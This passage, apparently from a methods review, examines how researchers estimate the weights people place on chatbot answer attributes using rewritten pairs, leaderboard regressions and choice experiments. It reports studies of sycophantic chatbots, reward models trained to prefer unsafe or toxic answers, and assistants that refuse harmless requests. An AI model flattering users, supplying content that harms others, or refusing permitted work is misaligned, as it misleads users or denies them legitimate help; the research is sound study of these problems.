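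To catch this, judges who don't know the instructions can score every answer on all four attributes. Each instruction should change its own attribute's score and leave the other three alone. If the leaks are modest, the researcher can correct for them. Here the instruction to write a deep answer would seem to be worth 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, and the two equations

brevity − 0.5 × depth = 0.1

depth − 0.5 × brevity = 0.4

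give back 0.4 for brevity and 0.6 for depth. The correction has a price, though. If the two uncorrected estimates are equally precise and independent, the researcher needs about 2.2 times as many labels for the same precision, and errors in the judges' scores carry over into the weights.

Scoring caution is particularly hard. When Belem and colleagues asked 129 people which of two texts expressed more certainty, their answers agreed only weakly (0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model that judged each pair in both orders matched the consensus better than the average person did (a correlation of 0.47 versus 0.34). A researcher could use such a model for most of the checking and have several people judge a sample.

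*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* includes a check of this kind. The researchers added one sentence to a chatbot's instructions, telling it to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning. The share of its arguments that supported the person's initial leaning rose from 62% to 77%, and the chatbot became more agreeable and more flattering in all 30 decision tasks. Because the sentence changed at least three things at once, this approach is acceptable for studying sycophancy as a whole, but not for estimating separate weights for flattery and one-sided arguments.

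### Five properties judged by people and reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to compare people with reward models on five properties: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used GPT-4o to create 100 pairs for each property. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from a public chatbot leaderboard. For sycophancy, they generated questions that contained an opinion, and for vagueness they used questions about language-processing research.

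Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Most judges were paid online workers in the US and UK. The vagueness pairs needed expertise, so three of the researchers, who knew what the experiment was about, labelled them. Four reward models, all trained on the same collection of preference data, scored the same pairs. The table shows how often people and reward models preferred the version with more of each property, and how retraining changed the disagreement between them.

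| Property | People | Reward models | Change in disagreement after retraining, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 34% | 60% | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | about 90% | about 90% | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | 21% | 48% | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | somewhat lower | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | far below the models' rate | about 61% | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

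On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, but the rate was only about 15% for structure and more than 50% for jargon. A rule that always picked the plainer answer would have disagreed with people on only 21% of the jargon pairs. General-purpose language models used as judges chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, while people were evenly split.

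Some of the disagreement on length is probably noise in the human labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. The length pairs scored 71.9%, while three people voting by coin flip would score 75% (or a little less if they sometimes called a tie). People clearly favored shorter answers overall, but the votes are weak evidence of which pairs were exceptions.

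Majority votes also exaggerate preferences. If each person independently picked the longer version 39% of the time, a majority of three would pick it about 34% of the time. The weight on length in a logit model would be −0.68 if the model were fitted to majority votes, but −0.45 if it were fitted to individual votes. Researchers estimating weights should therefore keep the individual votes.

Jargon is an example of what controlled pairs can add to ordinary labels. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, people chose the answer with jargon 54% of the time when only one answer had any. In the rewritten pairs, people chose it 21% of the time. Jargon in natural answers may often come with expertise or detail that people like. But the questions and the labelers also differed, and some of the rewrites were extreme. In one, exercise "promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI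 normalization", which few people would choose over a plain sentence about body weight.

The vagueness pairs come closest of the five to testing depth. One version touches on many aspects of the topic, while the other goes deeper into one aspect at roughly the same length, which avoids much of the usual overlap between depth and length. But the preference for the deeper answer came only from the three researchers, so an obvious next step is to repeat the test with experts who don't know its purpose.

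### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues also used rewriting to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither response had the unwanted property, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and kept people's original preference. They then retrained the models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each property.

Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Only the improvements for jargon and vagueness were clearly distinguishable from zero. The intervals are probably too wide, because they were computed as if the results before and after retraining came from different pairs.

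Disagreement between the reward models and people rose slightly for structure and sycophancy. The models had preferred lists about as often as people did, and retraining made them prefer lists less. The response with the property always lost in the new training pairs, so the pairs contained no information about how much people mind the property. Measured preferences could provide a target. When the researchers retrained for length, jargon and vagueness together, the models' rate of preferring longer answers fell from 60% to 45%. People's rate was 34%, so a developer would know to continue retraining for length, whereas structure had needed no correction.

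### Smaller differences

Researchers can also create matched pairs without double rewriting, by generating many versions and selecting the ones they need. Juzek and Ward (2025) did this in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* to test whether human feedback explains why language models overuse words such as "nuanced" and "underscore". A Llama model wrote 500 scientific abstracts for each of 50 sets of keywords. For 30 of these sets, Juzek and Ward picked two abstracts of similar length that differed greatly in how many of the overused words they contained.

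People chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward calculated this from the 4,039 ratings left after they excluded nearly half of their 400 participants, mostly for failing attention checks. The difference is significant in their main test, but that test treats all ratings as independent, even though they come from only 30 pairs and about 200 people. They also fitted a model that accounts for this, but the test they report for it compares the preference rate with zero instead of 50%. The standard error works out to about 1.6 points, which puts 52.4% only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, so the evidence for a preference is weaker than it looks.

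The preference also seems to depend on the word. When the version with more of these words contained "nuanced", people chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward hadn't planned this comparison, so the difference may be due to chance. Because Llama wrote every abstract from keywords alone, the two versions in a pair could also describe different findings. Selecting texts avoids the side effects of rewriting them but gives the researcher less control over their content.

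The effect of extra sycophancy was also small when people's choices could have consequences. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, participants wanted the same chatbot again after about 65% of conversations. The more sycophantic version lowered that share by 1.5 points (95% interval for the change roughly −3.1 to 0.1), while using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o raised it by 5.6 points. The small effect fits the even split in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues. But the standard chatbot was already sycophantic, so the experiment tested only the effect of adding more flattery and didn't measure whether people would want a blunt assistant.

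### Perceived and actual accuracy

A researcher can make an answer less accurate by changing a date or a dose, but readers respond only to errors they notice. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people compared 96 pairs of answers with the relevant background material available. They called 39 pairs equally good. In 41 of the other 57 (72%), they preferred the answer that a language model had scored as more correct. The model may have misjudged some of the other 16 pairs.

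On hard questions, readers can even favor wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people agreed with 78% of incorrect answers and 67% of correct ones when the answers came without explanations or sources. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so this reversal is unlikely to hold for typical questions. But an experiment based on such questions would give accuracy a negative weight, even if every participant wanted the truth.

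A small calculation shows why choices alone cannot settle the matter. Let q be the chance that a reader correctly identifies the more accurate of two answers, and v the chance that the reader chooses the answer they believe to be more accurate. The chance of choosing the answer that is in fact more accurate is

P = qv + (1 − q)(1 − v)

Suppose one group cares a lot about accuracy (v = 0.9) but often misses errors (q = 0.7). Another group cares less (v = 0.7) but is good at finding errors (q = 0.9). Both choose the more accurate answer 66% of the time, so both have an estimated accuracy weight of 0.66. If the groups could see which answer was more accurate, the weights would be 2.2 for the first and 0.85 for the second.

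The weights on other properties can include part of the value people place on accuracy. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports experiments that crossed three lengths of explanation with three levels of expressed certainty. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Someone who prefers a long answer may therefore be choosing it because it seems more accurate, which would increase the estimated weight on length.

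Experience with a model doesn't necessarily correct such impressions. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found that seeing a model's answer raised people's accuracy by about 6 to 7 points but their confidence by more. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the more sycophantic chatbot made people more certain of their decisions than the standard one did but reduced their errors by less, although the difference in errors was not always significant.

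A study in India shows how a lack of medical knowledge can look like indifference to accuracy. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, showed 100 adults in Bangalore pairs of chatbot conversations about a cold, a child's diarrhea and a headache. Both chatbots gave the same diagnosis, but one followed medical guidelines and the other recommended a common but inappropriate treatment, such as antibiotics for a cold. Fifty-four percent of participants accepted the inappropriate advice in at least two of the three cases. Raghunath and colleagues describe this as a majority rejecting the guidelines, but a sample of 100 people is too small to rule out an even split.

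Among participants with a university degree, 64% mostly chose the guideline advice, compared with 28% of those who had at most finished school. Many participants believed that antibiotics work for almost anything, and only two of the 100 gave as a reason for choosing the guideline advice that antibiotics don't work against viruses. The gap therefore doesn't show that the less educated group cares less about good medicine.

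Raghunath and colleagues then added a short explanation to the guideline advice, for example that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not the common cold. Of 100 new participants, 85% mostly chose the guideline advice. The treatments were the same as before, so the explanation must account for most of the change. It may have corrected people's beliefs, but it may also have made the chatbot seem more knowledgeable, as one participant remarked. Adding an equally long explanation to the inappropriate advice would help separate these effects.

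Surveys that state an accuracy rate don't require people to detect errors, although people may not picture the errors. A text experiment could combine the two approaches by telling half of the participants what a fact-checker found, such as "one of the twenty claims is false". If 90% of this group chose the more accurate answer and 66% of the other group did, v would be 0.9 and q would be (0.66 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.7. The notice might make people pay more attention to errors than they normally would, so 0.9 could be somewhat too high. Still, the informed group gives a better estimate of how much people value accuracy, and the difference between the groups shows how much less accuracy affects their choices when they have to find the errors themselves.

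### From single effects to tradeoffs

When two responses differ in only one property, people's choices between them measure that property's effect, but nobody has to give up one good thing for another. A researcher could in principle still compare effects across separate tests, assuming that the logit model is correct and that people choose equally consistently in each test. Under those assumptions, the individual votes implied by the majorities in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues give a weight of about −0.45 for the longer rewrites and about −0.88 for the rewrites with jargon, so added jargon would be about twice as bad as added length.

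That ratio isn't much use to a developer, because GPT-4o decided how much length and jargon to add. The researcher would first have to express the changes in units, such as 100 words or five technical terms. Choices may also be more consistent in one test than in the other, particularly if one difference is easy to spot and the other requires careful reading. These problems are smaller when both properties vary within the same experiment.

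Separate tests also miss interactions. In the apology experiment, people preferred explanations overall, but they preferred empathy when the chatbot had made a sexist assumption. Some saw the explanation, which blamed biases in the training data, as an excuse. Jargon might similarly bother people more in a long answer than in a short one. Testing this requires pairs that compare a short answer with jargon to a long one in plain language, and none of these experiments deliberately included such pairs.

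## Regressions on preference labels already collected

Developers and researchers have published hundreds of thousands of pairwise labels, so reusing them is the cheapest way to estimate weights. A researcher measures attributes of both responses in each pair, such as length or number of citations, and fits the usual logit model to the differences, even though nobody planned those differences.

### Style control

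LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, is a public website where users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by their Bradley-Terry scores. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the regression:

P(A wins) = logistic(score of A's model − score of B's model + γ × style difference)

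The regression used the difference in length divided by the combined length of both answers. Twenty extra tokens (word pieces) therefore count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The regression also included headers, lists and bold text, but length had by far the largest effect. Controlling for style moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B.

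The idea came partly from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which estimates how often an automated judge would prefer a model's answers if they were as long as the competing ones. This correction raised the correlation between the judge's ranking and LMArena's from 0.94 to 0.98. LMArena's ranking had no length correction at the time, so the judge had probably favored long answers even more than people did.

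A leaderboard uses γ to remove the effect of style from the rankings, but γ also estimates how much people value length. Li and colleagues warn against reading γ as a causal effect. For example, when a model explains its reasoning step by step, the answer becomes longer and often better, so the regression attributes part of the explanation's value to length.

### How a missing attribute changes the weight on length

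The four-attribute example shows how large this error can be. Brevity has a weight of 0.4 and depth a weight of 0.6, and in 380 of 400 pairs the shorter answer is also the shallower one. A researcher who measures both attributes gets estimates that are imprecise but right on average. If the researcher measures only length, the estimated weight on brevity is about −0.14, so people seem to prefer long answers, although they would choose the shorter of two equally deep ones. Collecting more labels would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

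A noisy measure of depth solves only part of the problem. If 16% of the variation in the depth scores is random error, the estimated weight on brevity is about 0.13, still only a third of the true value. Depth hardly varies independently of length, so even a little noise can hide most of the variation that distinguishes the two.

### Whether length keeps its effect

Studies differ on whether length still matters once a regression includes other features. *SciArena* (2025), which analyzes researchers' votes on answers to scientific questions, reports a length coefficient of 0.141. It cites 0.25 for Chatbot Arena, 0.27 for Vision Arena and 0.33 for Search Arena, and treats its own lower figure as a sign of more reliable labels. But less consistent voting would also shrink the coefficient, so a low coefficient is not good evidence of reliability.

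*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 preferences from clinicians who put their own medical questions to pairs of models. The preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. After controlling for the models, formatting and citations, the coefficient on length was 0.118 (95% interval −0.073 to 0.322), which means that an answer one standard deviation longer wins an otherwise even comparison about 53% of the time.

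Wu and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that length doesn't meaningfully affect perceived quality, because the interval runs from a 48% to a 58% win rate and includes the coefficient of 0.25 reported for Chatbot Arena. The formatting estimates are clearer but odd, with a coefficient of 0.631 for bold text and −0.399 for lists. Wu and colleagues count a list item wherever a hyphen or an asterisk comes before a space. In the raw text of an answer, bold phrases often end with asterisks and a space, so a literal count would record many of them as list items too. The two coefficients may therefore provide little evidence of what clinicians think of lists.

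The clinicians could also explain their votes, and did so for 153 of them. About a third of these explanations mentioned depth and detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy. This fits with a small effect of length, since clinicians can value detail without valuing extra words.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalyzed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons, controlling for the models, the citations and how much of each answer's content was missing from the other. The table shows how the chance of being preferred changed when an answer had one standard deviation more of each feature than its rival. It also shows their results for ResearchQA, a dataset with 169 usable comparisons.

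| Feature | SciArena, in points (95% interval) | ResearchQA, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −1.2 (−3.4 to 1.0) | +21.4 (13.9 to 29.0) |
| Content missing from the other answer | +4.2 (1.0 to 7.4) | −0.2 (−8.7 to 8.2) |
| Diversity of cited sources | +1.8 (0.1 to 3.5) | +11.7 (5.3 to 18.0) |
| Number of citations | −3.6 (−5.3 to −1.8) | −6.5 (−12.9 to −0.1) |

In SciArena, length seems to have little value once the regression controls for new content. But new content is one of the main reasons to write a longer answer, so the length coefficient is closer to a weight on padding than to the total effect of a longer answer.

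The large effect in ResearchQA may come from an omitted variable. Every comparison was between GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Hou and colleagues did not control for which model wrote each answer. If one model usually wrote longer answers and people preferred its answers for other reasons, the estimated effect of length would include that preference. Hou and colleagues suggest that differences in annotators, instructions and responses could also explain the contrast.

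The citation results are more consistent. In both datasets, experts preferred more varied sources but fewer citations overall. With diversity held constant, many extra citations will repeat sources the answer already cites, so experts may simply dislike repetition.

Ordinary users seem to favor citations even when they are irrelevant. *Search Arena* (2025) found a coefficient of 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so a developer who trained on those votes would reward both almost equally. *SciArena*, by contrast, found that researchers clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations.

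### Reasoning and nuance

*Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 7,960 English conversations from the PRISM data with a regression that did not include response length. Google's Perspective API, a text classifier, estimated the probability that each response showed reasoning, nuance, compassion, toxicity and several other attributes. The regression used these estimates to predict which response in each conversation got the highest score.

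Reasoning and nuance had a correlation of about 0.9, so Kyrychenko and colleagues multiplied them into a single variable. This variable was the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 1.036. A rise of 10 percentage points in it increases the odds of the highest score by about 11%, since exp(0.1036) is 1.11. They report 18% because they divided the increase for a 100-point rise by 10.

We can't tell from this how much nuance people would give up for better reasoning, because the two have no separate weights. Length may also explain part of the effect, since responses with more reasons and viewpoints are usually longer. Chen and colleagues found that length was the strongest predictor of scores in the same dataset.

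More toxic responses were more likely to get the highest score in a conversation (a coefficient of 0.729), but they had lower scores on average (−0.659 in a regression on the logarithm of the score). This could be because people who preferred a toxic response scored it only slightly above the alternatives, while people who disliked one gave it a very low score. Pairwise labels don't record the size of these differences, so a reward model trained on them could learn to favor toxicity.

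### Finding features automatically

In all of these analyses, the researchers chose the features in advance and may have missed important ones. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead used an algorithm to find the features in seven datasets, including LMArena, PRISM and HH. They converted each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, and subtracted one list from the other in each pair of responses. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that reconstructs its input from a few active features. It had 32 features for each dataset, with about four active in an average pair.

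A language model compared the responses in five pairs in which a feature was strong and described how they differed, for example "uses emojis". Another model applied the description to 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues kept the feature only if these judgments matched the feature's values better than chance. They then used each feature to predict the labels, controlling for the difference in word count.

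Predicting from the features achieved, on average, 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model averaged 0.766. The share was 93% on LMArena but only 30% on HH, where the right response may depend more on the prompt. In one dataset, 60% of people's written explanations for their preferences matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

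Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems, because their method was unlikely to detect whether an answer was right. The 93% therefore applies to the more subjective conversations that remained, and the weights can't show how much accuracy people would give up for brevity.

*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) partly fills this gap by adding models' benchmark scores to a mixed logit model of LMArena votes. Voters generally preferred answers from models with higher scores and strongly disliked tentative answers. But a model's benchmark score is the same for all its answers, so this analysis doesn't show how voters react to an error in a particular answer. The estimates would be more useful for comparing whole models than for setting the weights in a reward.

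### Refusals and harm to other people

The strongest preference Movva and colleagues found on LMArena was against refusals, which were associated with a win rate 31 percentage points lower at the same length. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other often provided unsafe content. People overwhelmingly chose the unsafe response. In HH, by contrast, responses that went along with violent or illegal requests had a win rate 14 points lower, so a developer who mixes the two datasets gives the reward model conflicting labels.

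Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the corrected data. Accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would get 25% right, so training on the original labels had led the model to score unsafe answers higher. Accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark didn't change significantly. The researchers didn't use the corrected model to train an assistant.

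Reversing these labels overrules people who may have reported their preferences accurately. The main argument for doing it is that someone else may bear the harm. If a user asks for help stalking an ex-partner, a detailed answer benefits the user but endangers the ex-partner, which economists call an externality. The weights in a logit model describe what the person choosing wants, so they include the victim's interests only as far as that person cares about them. A choice experiment with the same users wouldn't solve this problem, because it would measure the same preferences more precisely.

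Overruling users also carries a risk. Assistants sometimes refuse harmless requests, so people can have good reasons to dislike refusals, and a developer who ignores those complaints will get an overcautious assistant. The feature that Movva and colleagues found was active in 16% of LMArena pairs, but a language model found explicit refusals in only 8.8% of the data. Reversing every label associated with the feature would therefore have changed many votes that had little to do with safety. Choosing only the strongest cases reduced this risk, but the researchers still decided that those votes should not count.

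It seems reasonable to decide whose preferences count by looking at who bears the risk. If a warning protects only the reader, the preferences of well-informed readers are a good guide to how often the assistant should give it. If an answer could help someone hurt other people, users' preferences should not decide whether the assistant provides it. A developer could ask a broad sample of the public, including people who might be harmed, which requests an assistant should refuse for everyone. Even then, a majority might care too little about a risk that falls on a small group.

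Users' preferences are still useful for deciding how to refuse. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), compared with full compliance, people reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. For example, an assistant could explain in general terms how a type of scam works without writing the scam message. But the form of the response explained 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found it, while the user's intent explained only 0.04%. This is another reason not to let such ratings determine which requests an assistant refuses.

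### Stated and derived importance

Researchers can measure stated importance by asking people which attributes matter to them, or derived importance by inferring it from their choices or ratings. In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, Huang (2026) measured both with 191 US caregivers. The caregivers first rated the importance of eight qualities. Each then saw two GPT-4o answers to each of three questions about childhood infections and rated every answer on the eight qualities and on overall satisfaction, for a total of 1,146 answer ratings.

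The odds ratios in the table show how much the odds of higher satisfaction increased with each extra point on a quality's five-point scale, when the other ratings stayed the same.

| Quality | Stated importance | Odds ratio for satisfaction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Middle | 2.53 (1.95 to 3.27) |
| Thoroughness (depth) | Middle | 2.15 (1.69 to 2.73) |
| Accuracy | Highest | 1.81 (1.38 to 2.36) |
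| Readability and style | Low | 1.75 (1.43 to 2.13) |
| Credibility | Highest | 1.52 (1.19 to 1.94) |
| Empathy | Lowest | 1.48 (1.27 to 1.72) |
| Clarity | Middle | 1.45 (1.14 to 1.86) |
| Comprehensiveness (breadth) | Middle | 1.05 (0.82 to 1.33) |

More than 80% of caregivers had rated the importance of accuracy and credibility as high or very high, yet usefulness and thoroughness predicted satisfaction better. Caregivers may still have been right about what matters to them, because the intervals for accuracy and usefulness overlap, and "usefulness" is close to an overall judgment of the answer, as helpfulness was in Li's decision tree.

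The result also depends on how finely the researcher divides the qualities. An answer that gains one point on both accuracy and credibility has about 2.75 times the odds of higher satisfaction (1.81 × 1.52), which is a larger effect than one point of usefulness. If Huang had asked about a single quality called "trustworthy information", it might well have come first in both rankings.

The importance of accuracy to caregivers is particularly hard to assess here because most answers had high ratings and caregivers could judge only whether an answer seemed correct. The change in satisfaction between four and five points of perceived accuracy doesn't show how much they would mind a dangerous mistake. Caregivers may rightly consider accuracy essential even if it explains little of their choice between two answers that seem correct.

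The written comments help explain the weak result for comprehensiveness. Of 415 negative comments, 120 were about answers that were too long or didn't get to the point, and 116 were about a lack of detail. People who wanted more detail often meant something specific, such as when to see a doctor, where the information came from or why the advice made sense. A survey that offers "short" and "detailed" as opposites would miss this, so it would be better to vary the length of the answer separately from whether it includes each of these things.

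Caregivers also disagreed about disclaimers. They often welcomed disclaimers in answers about doses or serious symptoms, but found them patronizing in answers that gave basic facts. A single weight on caution would average over these situations and could be near zero even if people cared about disclaimers in both.

### What a dataset can measure

Movva and colleagues distinguish a preference dataset's measurable preferences, the attributes that differ between the two responses in a pair, from its expressed preferences, the attributes that predict which response people choose. If the two responses in every pair are equally cautious, the dataset can't show whether people prefer caution, however many labels it has.

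In PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, the way responses were generated in effect determined which preferences the labels could measure. Both projects asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's responses differed more in topic and content, because one model wrote four at a time under an instruction to express diverse values.

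An attribute can vary and still get a misleading weight. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. But 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left-leaning, so it is unlikely that most of them objected to environmentalism. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the prompts. The regression did not account for relevance, and a reward model trained on these labels could learn to avoid the subject even when someone asks about it.

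Some missing attributes aren't in the text. Caoui finds that reasoning models are less popular than their benchmark scores would suggest, and attributes this to their slower answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting, which helps with this problem.

The estimated weights also depend on the prompts, which users on public platforms choose themselves. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, which extends style control to emotional tone, found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. The average weight on a negative tone therefore depends on how many people make such requests. The mix of models affects the weights too, because it determines which kinds of answers users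 compare.

In a choice experiment, the researcher decides what the data can measure. For example, the researcher can mention sustainability in answers to questions where it is relevant, and put known errors in some answers. Rewriting the responses, as in the experiments described earlier, helps show whether an attribute causes people's choices.

An existing dataset can provide first guesses at the weights and show what a new experiment needs to add. A developer needs only the responses to check which attributes vary, so this can be done before paying anyone to label them. If caution never varies, or varies only together with length, the developer can add pairs in which it varies separately.

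## Ignored attributes and other errors in people's choices

Even when a researcher plans every comparison, people may choose without considering all the attributes shown, which is called attribute non-attendance. If someone picks the shorter of two answers without checking any claims, the choice reveals little about how much accuracy that person would give up for brevity. Non-attendance can badly distort estimated tradeoff rates, because the standard logit model assumes that everyone weighs every attribute.

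### Why people ignore attributes

Some people ignore an attribute to save effort, although they would care about it in daily life. Others ignore it because they don't care about it. The levels may also be too close together to matter, such as 94% and 95% accuracy. People may also be unable to judge the attribute, for example if they can't tell which of two answers about tax law is right.

All four causes look alike in the data because the attribute has no effect on the choice. But a weight of zero is correct for someone who is indifferent and wrong for someone who is saving effort or can't spot the error. When the levels are too close, the result holds for the range in the survey but may not hold for larger differences. Hensher, Rose and Greene (2012), in *Inferring attribute non-attendance from stated choice data*, warn that a researcher's choice of levels and ranges can lead people to ignore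 an attribute.

Some respondents refuse to make a tradeoff. Hoyos, Mariel and Meyerhoff (2010), in *Comparing the performance of different approaches to deal with attribute non-attendance*, mention respondents who ignore the cost of an environmental policy in protest at having to put a price on nature. Others base every choice on one attribute. Someone who always chooses the more accurate answer, however small the difference, has no tradeoff rate between accuracy and brevity for a survey to estimate.

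A researcher can partly separate the causes by changing the task. The fact-checker's notice proposed earlier can rule out indifference to accuracy, and widening the gap between levels from 1 point to 10, for example, can show whether the original levels were too close.

### How ignoring an attribute changes a tradeoff rate

Suppose an attribute has a weight of 1 for 70% of people and the other 30% ignore it. When two answers differ only in this attribute, people who consider it pick the better answer 73% of the time, and the rest pick it half the time. The overall share is 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 66%. A logit model that assumes the same weight for everyone would estimate the weight as 0.67. Any tradeoff rate with this attribute in the denominator is then about 50% too high, because 1 / 0.67 is about 1.5.

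In the four-attribute example, brevity is worth 3.3 points of accuracy. If 30% of people ignore accuracy, its weight falls from 1.2 to 0.79, and brevity seems to be worth about 5 points. If they ignore brevity instead, its weight falls from 0.4 to 0.28, and it seems to be worth only 2.3 points. The direction of the error therefore depends on which attribute people ignore. Hoyos and colleagues simulated the second case, with 20%, 40% or 60% of respondents ignoring an environmental attribute. Their estimates of willingness to pay for it were too low by roughly those percentages.

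Whether 5 points is a mistake depends on why 30% of people ignored accuracy. If they were saving effort but share the others' values, the correct rate is 3.3. If they really don't care about accuracy, 3.3 is correct only for the other 70%, and no single rate describes everyone.

Interest in the problem grew after *The implications of Willingness to Pay of Respondents Ignoring Specific Attributes* (Hensher, Rose and Greene, 2005) showed that ignoring attributes significantly changed how much car commuters in Sydney seemed willing to pay to save time. A forerunner of that article, *Information Processing Strategies in Stated Choice Studies* (Hensher, 2004), gives figures for 502 commuters, who each made between 6 and 15 choices among routes with three to six attributes and reported which attributes they had ignored. Among those who saw only three attributes (total time, total cost and the uncertainty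 of the travel time), 39% said they ignored the cost and 42% the uncertainty.

Hensher estimated the weights twice, first assuming that everyone had considered every attribute, and then removing each attribute for the people who said they had ignored it. The weight on total cost was 39% larger in the second model, while the weights on most kinds of travel time changed by 6% or less. By this comparison, the first model overstated the value of travel time by 6 to 44%, depending on the kind.

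The 6% figure for commuters who saw three attributes is probably a mistake. The second model's published value of 10.57 dollars an hour is what you get by dividing their weight on time by the weight on running cost, which they never saw. Dividing by the weight on total cost instead gives about 7.20 dollars an hour, which makes the overstatement around 50%. That is also closer to what the worked example predicts when 39% of people ignore the denominator.

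Later results vary. In the studies that Hoyos and colleagues reviewed, accounting for ignored attributes lowered one set of estimates by up to 60% and raised another by 15 to 67%, while three Swedish experiments showed no significant change.

### Asking people what they ignored

The simplest way to detect non-attendance is to ask people which attributes they ignored, as Hensher did, but their answers are unreliable. *Making use of respondent reported processing information to understand attribute importance* (Hess and Hensher, 2013) cites earlier results in which people who said they had ignored an attribute still responded to it, though less than others did. "I ignored it" often seems to mean "it mattered little to me", so setting such a person's weight to zero can understate the attribute's effect on their choices.

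Hess and Hensher therefore treat a person's answer about ignoring an attribute as further evidence of how important it is to them. Their model includes this importance as an unobserved variable. Higher importance makes the person less likely to report ignoring the attribute and also multiplies its weight in their choices. They fitted the model to data from 237 Australian drivers, who each made 16 choices between their usual route and two alternatives. This model gave the most plausible values of travel time, and a model that took the drivers' reports at face value gave the least plausible ones.

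A single question at the end of a survey also misses changes in which attributes people ignore from one task to the next. *What are the consequences of ignoring attributes in choice experiments* (Colombo, Christie and Hanley) distinguishes people who always, sometimes or never consider an attribute. Hoyos and colleagues describe a wind power survey in which people were asked after each of five tasks which attributes they had ignored, and only a minority had ignored the same ones every time. *Accounting for attribute-level non-attendance in a health choice experiment* (Erdem, Campbell and Hole, 2015) adds that people may ignore particular levels of an attribute. For example, a reader might skip over small differences in length but reject any answer that fills the whole screen.

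### Recording what people look at

Instead of asking people, eye tracking uses a camera to record where they look and for how long. A researcher can then count the cells in an attribute table that someone never looked at. A cheaper method hides each cell until the person clicks on it. Hoyos and colleagues describe a study of this kind on potatoes that differed in texture, nutrition, origin and price. People left just over a fifth of the information unopened, and accounting for this had a fairly small effect on estimated willingness to pay.

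These records are better evidence that someone missed an attribute than that they used it. A person who never opened the price can't have weighed it, but one who opened it may still have disregarded it. The records are harder to interpret when people read full texts, because depth and caution aren't shown in separate cells. An eye tracker can show that someone read the sentence with the wrong dose, but not whether they noticed the error.

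Reading time is a crude measure of attention that labeling companies could collect at almost no cost. Two 300-word answers take about two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A labeler who chooses after 15 seconds has probably judged only the length, the layout and perhaps the opening lines.

### Inferring ignored attributes from the choices

The third approach uses only the choices. A latent class model assumes that people belong to a few unobserved groups with different weights. To detect non-attendance, the researcher creates a class for each combination of considered and ignored attributes and fixes the ignored ones at zero. With K attributes there are 2^K classes, so six attributes give 64. The likelihood of one person's choices is

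L = Σ (share of class s) × Π P(choice in task t, given the weights of class s)

The sum runs over the classes, and the product runs over the person's tasks. The researcher estimates the nonzero weights and the class shares together, often assuming that ignoring one attribute is independent of ignoring another. This assumption reduces the number of shares to estimate from 63 to K.

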